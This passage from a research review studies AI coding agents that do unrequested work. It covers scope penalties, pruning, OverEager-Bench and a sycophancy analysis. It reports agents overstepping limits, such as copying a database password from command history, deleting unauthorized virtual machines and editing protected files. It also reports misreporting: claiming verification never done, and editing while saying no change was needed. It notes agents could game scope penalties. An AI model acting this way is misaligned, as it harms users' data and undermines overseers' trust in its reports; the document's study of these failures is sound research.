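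*CROCODIL* (2026) describes a charge that depends on the size of the task. It compares the model's edit to a function with the developer's:

R = 1/(1 + α × D_m/D_h)

D_m and D_h measure the size of the model's and the developer's edits. Each equals (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1). The constant α sets how steep the penalty is. With α = 1, a model edit as large as the developer's scores 0.5.

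For the date parser, swapping day and month changes two characters on one line, so D_h is 3 × 2 = 6. If the model also adds 80 characters of validation on three more lines, D_m is 83 × 5 = 415 and the score falls from 0.5 to 0.014. If the developer's fix had changed 200 characters on ten lines, the same addition would lower the score only to 0.36. Extra work, even when useful, therefore lowers the score much more when the requested fix is small.

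An unchanged function scores best under this formula. Its D_m is 1, so it would score 0.86 on the date bug and almost 1 on the larger task. The penalty is therefore safe only with a reward for correctness that outweighs it. The formula also requires a developer's patch for every training task, and any excess in that patch reduces the penalty for the agent's own excess.

### Charging for steps outside a subtask

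Other developers penalize an agent for the steps it takes instead of the size of the result. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that splits its work into subtasks. For each subtask, the agent writes itself an instruction, does the work in a separate record and returns a short report. An AI judge reads the instruction and the report. If the judge decides that the agent strayed from the subtask, everything the agent wrote during that subtask gets a penalty of 0.2.

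After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent stayed within the bounds of 76.2% of its subtasks on research questions and 41.9% on SWE-bench Verified. With the penalty, those figures were 89.5% and 75.4%, and the agent solved slightly more tasks. But the training also included two other new penalties, so the improvement may not come from this one. The agent's average number of tool calls on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.5 to 96.5, so it wasn't doing less work.

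The agent in *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) saves its progress at several points, chooses which point to return to and writes an instruction for what to do next. A judge looks at each search the agent runs and each document it opens, because a judge that reads only the agent's report can miss work the report leaves out. The judge labels each action as in scope, necessary verification, redundant, out of scope or uncertain. Only "out of scope" leads to a penalty, which is 0.2 for the turn that contains the action.

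The penalty is weaker than it looks. In training, each turn of a successful search receives a value that determines how much more or less probable it becomes:

value = (1 + Q − average success)/s

Q is −0.2 for a turn with an out-of-scope action and 0 for an ordinary turn. The average covers eight attempts at the same question, and s measures how much their results vary. If half of the attempts succeed, the numerator for a turn in a successful attempt is 0.5 if the turn is ordinary and 0.3 if it is penalized. Training therefore still makes the out-of-scope action more likely, but less strongly than it would without the penalty. It makes the action less likely only when more than 80% of the attempts succeed. Failed searches aren't penalized.

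Because the penalty is mild, a wrong label does limited harm. If the judge wrongly penalizes a detour that led to the answer, the agent usually still gets credit for it. On hard questions, though, the penalty does little to reduce detours.

The trained agent answered 48.8% of questions correctly, compared with 41.5% and 42.8% for two agents with other designs. Li, Cheng and colleagues didn't train the agent without the penalty, so the result doesn't show that the penalty helped. They also used it only for research questions, not for code.

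In both systems, "scope" means the instruction that the agent wrote for itself, not what the user asked for. An agent could therefore easily avoid the penalty by writing broader instructions. For example, an agent fixing the date parser could write "fix the date and document the formats", add the README page and stay in scope.

### Removing the excess afterwards

Instead of penalizing extra code, a developer can delete it once the agent has finished. Deleting leftover debugging code would remove little of the unneeded code, because Goel and colleagues traced less than 4% of it to debugging steps. Agents wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the fix, so the researchers tried three other ways to remove it.

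One method stopped the agent as soon as its own tests passed. Another, the self-audit, asked the same model or a closely related one to justify each block of the patch and drop any it couldn't. The third, pruning, undid every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's tests or the project's existing tests.

| Method | Share of unneeded code removed | Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
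|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Almost none | Not reported | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The methods covered different sets of patches, so small differences between their results mean little. "Unneeded" here means unneeded according to the stricter check, which uses the developer's patch as its standard.

Pruning found almost twice as much of the unneeded code as the self-audit did. However, more than half of what it deleted was needed, and it broke about one working patch in nine. Most of the code it wrongly deleted handled situations that no available test covered. In the date parser, pruning would delete a correct fix to the second function if nobody had written a test for it. But it would keep patch B's validation if one of the four new tests checked that an empty string raises an error. If developers trained agents on pruned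 patches, the agents might learn to protect their additions by writing tests for them.

The self-audit's errors are less harmful, since they mostly leave unneeded code in place. The models also showed some ability to judge scope. Among blocks that the tests didn't need, they dropped 40.5% of those that changed behavior in a way the developer's version didn't, compared with 14.7% of those that matched the developer's version. The self-audit is safer when nobody will check the result, while pruning is better for suggesting deletions to a reviewer.

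Goel and colleagues also recommend training new models on agents' past work only after removing the code that the tests don't need. This could make later patches leaner, but it could also teach models to leave out behavior that developers want, since some of the code that would be removed matches what the developer's version does.

### Flagging actions that nobody authorized

None of these methods would reliably catch an agent that deletes the only copy of a password file, because the harm comes from the action rather than the size of the patch. Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench to measure such behavior. The benchmark counts an unauthorized action as overeager if it changes something or reads sensitive data.

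The benchmark has 500 harmless requests, each with traps that the agent can avoid while still doing the job. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, check the agent's commands and the state of the files for signs that it triggered a trap. The rules resemble the failure clauses in a rubric, but they apply to the agent's actions. The researchers require that a scripted cautious agent trigger fewer traps than a scripted reckless one, to ensure that each scenario can be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

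In one run, the user asked an agent to deploy a service to a test server. The agent searched the command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment. The benchmark counted the run as both complete and overeager.

In a sample of 50 runs, the rules caught all 19 that human annotators considered overeager, but they also flagged six that the annotators considered acceptable. If developers used the rules to penalize agents, about a quarter of the penalties in such a sample would be unjustified. All six errors came from one type of scenario, so they may be easy to fix. A further limitation is that rules can only cover actions that someone anticipated, whereas the people who rejected excessive help in HALO could object to anything they saw.

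An agent that did nothing would never be overeager, so penalizing only unauthorized actions would reward inaction. Qu and colleagues therefore report task completion separately. Agents running in the OpenHands software were overeager in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% in three other products. They also completed slightly more tasks on average (74.8% against 69.9–73.5%), so doing less work doesn't explain their lower rate. All the products ran with confirmation requests switched off, and in normal use a person might have stopped some of the harmful actions.

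The benchmark also showed that stating an agent's limits in the request can hide overeager behavior. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that were identical except for a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that includes the statement mostly measures whether an agent can follow a list of permissions.

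The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand and consider the result an upper bound. In the full benchmark, where other features of the scenarios varied too, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of scenarios that left the limits unstated and 11.8% of those that stated them, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores on the 76 scenarios also varied between rounds. With the limits unstated, one configuration scored 21.1% in one round and 6.6% in another.

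Training could have the same problem. If every training request listed its permissions, an agent could avoid all penalties by obeying the list and never learn to work out what an ordinary request allows. The programmer with the date bug, for example, is unlikely to write that the agent may edit the format string but not rename the helper function. Developers would need to leave the limits out of many training requests, and the grader would then have to infer the limits the user intended.

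## Whether overeager agents are being sycophantic

Sycophancy means, roughly, winning a user's approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. Patch B would fit that definition if the programmer liked its README page and tests but its validation later crashed the program. But most published definitions concern what a model says, not how much work it does. Two developers have explained why their agents overreach, and both point to task completion rather than approval. The most direct argument for sycophancy comes from a study in which a simulated user kept asking for more edits, so the agents may just have been obedient.

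### Competing definitions

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition of sycophancy. They sorted the behaviors studied by whether the model responds to the user's positions or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. None of these categories is about doing extra work. Forty-four papers studied models that openly give up a correct answer for the user's mistaken one, 30 studied open agreement with opinions, and 12 studied direct praise, with some papers in several groups.

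Even tests of conversation can give conflicting results about which models are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models yield to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in advice. Neither score would be a good guide to how a model edits code.

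Some definitions of sycophancy are broader. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a 2021 description by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that covers conduct as well as speech. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule with three conditions. The table applies these and three other definitions to the README page and the rename in patch B.

| Definition of sycophancy | Proposed by | Would the README page and the rename count? |
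|---|---|---|
| Matching the user's beliefs instead of the truth | Sharma and colleagues | No, the programmer expressed no belief about them |
| Moving toward the user's position further than the evidence justifies | Atwell and colleagues | No, for the same reason |
| Protecting the user's self-image too much | Cheng and colleagues | No |
| Responding to a user's cue by moving toward it, with a loss of "epistemic integrity" | Li, Barry and colleagues | Only if the programmer had hinted at wanting them |
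| Doing whatever makes the user happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions, whatever happens later | Cotra | Yes, if they please at first and cause trouble later |

Li and colleagues use "epistemic integrity" to mean qualities such as factual accuracy, consistency and independent judgment. A simple request to fix a date gives an agent almost nothing to agree with. If the programmer had called the parser a mess and the agent had rewritten sound code to go along with that opinion, the rewrite could count as sycophancy.

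Researchers have begun to call agents sycophantic too, but not always for doing too much. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the term to a model that promises to read each file itself and then uses a batch tool instead.

Even if patch B is sycophantic under a broad definition, it may not have the same cause as flattery. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that a model represents agreement and praise separately and that each can be adjusted independently. If two accepted forms of sycophancy can be separated like this, training a model not to flatter may not make its patches any smaller.

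### Why they might share a cause

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 88.7% agreed that learning from human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. If raters also prefer agents that do more than was asked, training on the same labels could make agents both sycophantic and overeager. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, for example, often failed to match people's judgments about both length and sycophancy.

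However, the survey didn't ask about extra work, and expert opinion can't replace an experiment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier research often didn't make clear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two strengthens sycophancy.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how user approval can shape a deployed model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

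OpenAI's evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it on April 28. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

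Short-term feedback would also favor patch B, whose problems appear only later. But OpenAI was describing conversation, and it doesn't report that the model did more work than users requested. The update also changed several things at once, so OpenAI's explanation is an informed diagnosis that doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up ratings.

### Why they might not

Some overeager agents go against what the user said, which doesn't seem like an attempt to win approval. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a user who authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them, it ran the cleanup on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work, and it stopped when the user objected.

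OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding mostly to the model being too eager to complete the task and interpreting instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly forbid. It suspects that the new model's greater persistence made serious cases more common, and it has seen stronger effects when the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, stresses persistence. In Kimi (2026), its announcement of the K3 model, Moonshot AI similarly links the model's "excessive proactiveness" to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks. Neither company reports a training experiment that tests its explanation.

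Rewards for completing tasks and rewards for approval can also overlap. In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward work that looks complete without checking that it is, though the paper doesn't test this. A model trained that way would learn to satisfy its grader, which could be a person, an AI judge or a weak set of tests.

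Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had an AI model play the user and continue 100 real coding sessions by asking only questions. Depending on the model under test, the agent edited files in 6 to 31 of the sessions. In one session, the user asked why the agent handled failures a certain way and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 answered "You're right on both counts" and edited three files. It may have been giving in to perceived criticism, or it may have treated the question as a task.

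In a separate test, a written project rule against changing protected files kept two of the three models from changing them, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did. Obeying the rule is consistent with almost any explanation of overeager behavior, but Kimi K3's violations are harder to explain as approval-seeking, unless it expected the user to care more about the finished feature than about the rule.

An agent looking for credit might also be expected to mention its extra work. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), a study of how coding agents restructure code, found that 36.6% of the restructurings were in commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages didn't mention restructuring. But some of these changes may have been necessary parts of a requested fix, and an agent that learned a habit from approval could keep it even when nobody is likely to notice the work.

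Developers' reports don't show whether sycophancy and overeagerness rise and fall together. OpenAI said in its GPT-5 system card that it had reduced sycophancy, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol seriously exceeded its authorization more often than GPT-5.5 did, but these comparisons involve different models and different measures. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports sycophancy separately from risky actions that the model initiates, and says the model did better on both than Sonnet 4.6.

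### Ten requests to refactor clean code

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri et al., 2026) tested whether agents stop editing when there is little left to improve. It used 60 Java programs, of which 50 were reference solutions to standard algorithm problems (13 to 229 lines) and 10 were highly graded student projects (about 1,400 to 2,100 lines). A simulated developer asked an agent to refactor each program, or restructure its code without changing what it does, and repeated the request until the agent had taken ten turns. The developer could not say what to change, where or why.

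With five models, this produced 3,000 turns. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of them, or about 15%, and no model reliably stopped changing the code for good.

The researchers measured editing before the first stop as follows:

churn = (lines added + lines deleted + lines edited)/(lines in the original program)

They added up this figure over all turns until the first turn without an edit. For a 40-line date parser, a churn of 9.4 would mean about 376 line changes, possibly including several changes to the same line. The table shows the averages for the algorithm programs. Runs that never stopped count as stopping at turn 10.

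| Model | First turn without an edit | Churn before the first stop | Churn after the first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Near 10 | 20.5 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 31.0 | None |

Opus stopped earliest but edited the most afterwards. It had more turns left, almost seven on average compared with about five for Sonnet, but this can't explain a nearly fivefold difference in later churn. On the student projects, every model had much lower churn before its first stop, between 0.47 and 0.88 times the original code.

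Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply after the first request and then leveled off, while dependencies between classes kept increasing. The agents also added far more named elements, such as classes and methods, than they removed. In the algorithm programs, Opus added an average of 42 and deleted about seven. GPT-5.4 later removed an average of 13 elements it had added itself.

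Agents also kept editing in smaller tests with different levels of reasoning effort, with large open-source projects, and with a simulated expert who gave concrete directions. The expert's requests increased churn before the first stop, which makes sense because they gave the agent specific work to do. Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the programs still worked after the edits.

### Sycophancy or obedience?

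The user asked for every round of edits, so the edits were within the request, unlike patch B's README page. Jiang and colleagues argue that an agent should decline once the code is clean, because any later edit complies with the request without improving the code. That makes the edits wasteful, but not necessarily sycophantic. GPT-5.4 had the highest churn, but it never left an algorithm program unchanged before the last turn, so there is little sign that it judged the code finished and edited it anyway.

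Opus's behavior is a stronger sign of sycophancy. Li and colleagues count giving in to repeated prompting as sycophancy if the user offers no better evidence, and Opus often resumed editing after it had stopped. But the repetition could itself be informative, because a programmer who asks for more cleanup after the agent has declined presumably still sees a problem, so the agent might reasonably look again. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent asked for a concrete goal, but the simulated developer wasn't allowed to give one.

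Jiang and colleagues also report that agents sometimes edited code in the same turn in which they said it needed no changes. On the student projects, Opus did this in 71.7% of the turns in which it made such a statement. The figure is unreliable because the researchers identified the statements with a keyword search. When they checked the search, they counted a match as correct only if the agent had made no edit in that turn, and 72% of matches passed. This implies that the search flagged about 597 turns, of which 430 had no edit. The researchers treat the other 167 as search errors when assessing the search, but as contradictions when assessing the agents. Some may be ordinary reports in which an agent describes one edit and says the rest of the code is fine.

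The experiment also included a request for edits in every turn, so it can't show how much the agents would have changed without being pressed. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) used a more open instruction, telling agents to "take the next step" in projects that turn mathematical proofs into code. The agents almost never deleted anything, while people were 8 to 86 times as likely to remove definitions. Agents can fail to prune code even when nobody repeatedly asks them to refactor it. But people also added definitions at a higher rate, so this isn't evidence that the agents did more work overall.

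### Tests that would separate the explanations

A follow-up to the refactoring study could vary how the user responds after an agent declines to change the code. Every user would say that leaving the code alone is fine, but some would sound disappointed. An obedient agent should stop in either case, while an agent that seeks approval should edit more when the user sounds disappointed.

Researchers could also vary whether the user says they prefer short patches. An agent that writes less for such a user may just be following a reasonable preference, so the test needs a case where the preference conflicts with the request. Suppose the programmer mentions liking one-line fixes, but the request clearly covers a second function with the same date bug. An approval-seeking agent would tend to leave out the second fix, while an agent that over-edits out of habit would make both fixes and still add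 the README page. Researchers could adapt *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users who differ in their roles and expectations, to run this test.

Researchers could also give an agent the same bug and tell it either that the programmer will read the patch or that software will merge it if the tests pass. If the agent adds less unrequested work when no person will read it, it is probably responding to expected approval. If it doesn't add less, approval during training could still have created the habit. The agent might also suspect that someone is watching, as some agents did in the refactoring study when the user's whole message was "refactor".

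*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) ran a related test on text answers, varying the social setting described in the prompt. When the prompt framed the conversation as a casual chat between friends, the model agreed with the user on 93% of the topics chosen to elicit sycophancy. It agreed on 5% with a neutral prompt and on 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. If over-editing barely changed under the same three prompts, that would be evidence against social pressure as the cause.

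To find out where the habit of doing extra work comes from, researchers would have to compare four copies of one model. One would be trained only on users' approval, one only on tests, and one on both, while the fourth would get no further training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the copy with no further training adds 4 unnecessary lines per fix, the approval copy 12, the test copy 5, and the copy trained on both 13. Approval would then account for 8 extra lines and tests for 1. Training on both would add 9, the sum of the two, so there would be no sign that combining them matters.

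The researchers would also measure how often each copy drops a correct diagnosis when the user wrongly objects. The case for a common cause would be much stronger if approval training increased both this behavior and over-editing. If training on tests increased only over-editing, then over-editing could develop without sycophancy.

Earlier experiments cover only parts of this design. Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, but they started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Wen and colleagues used rewards that imitated human judgment, but didn't measure unrequested work. A cleaner comparison would start from a model with no preference training. Otherwise, even the copy trained only on tests could inherit a habit of seeking approval.
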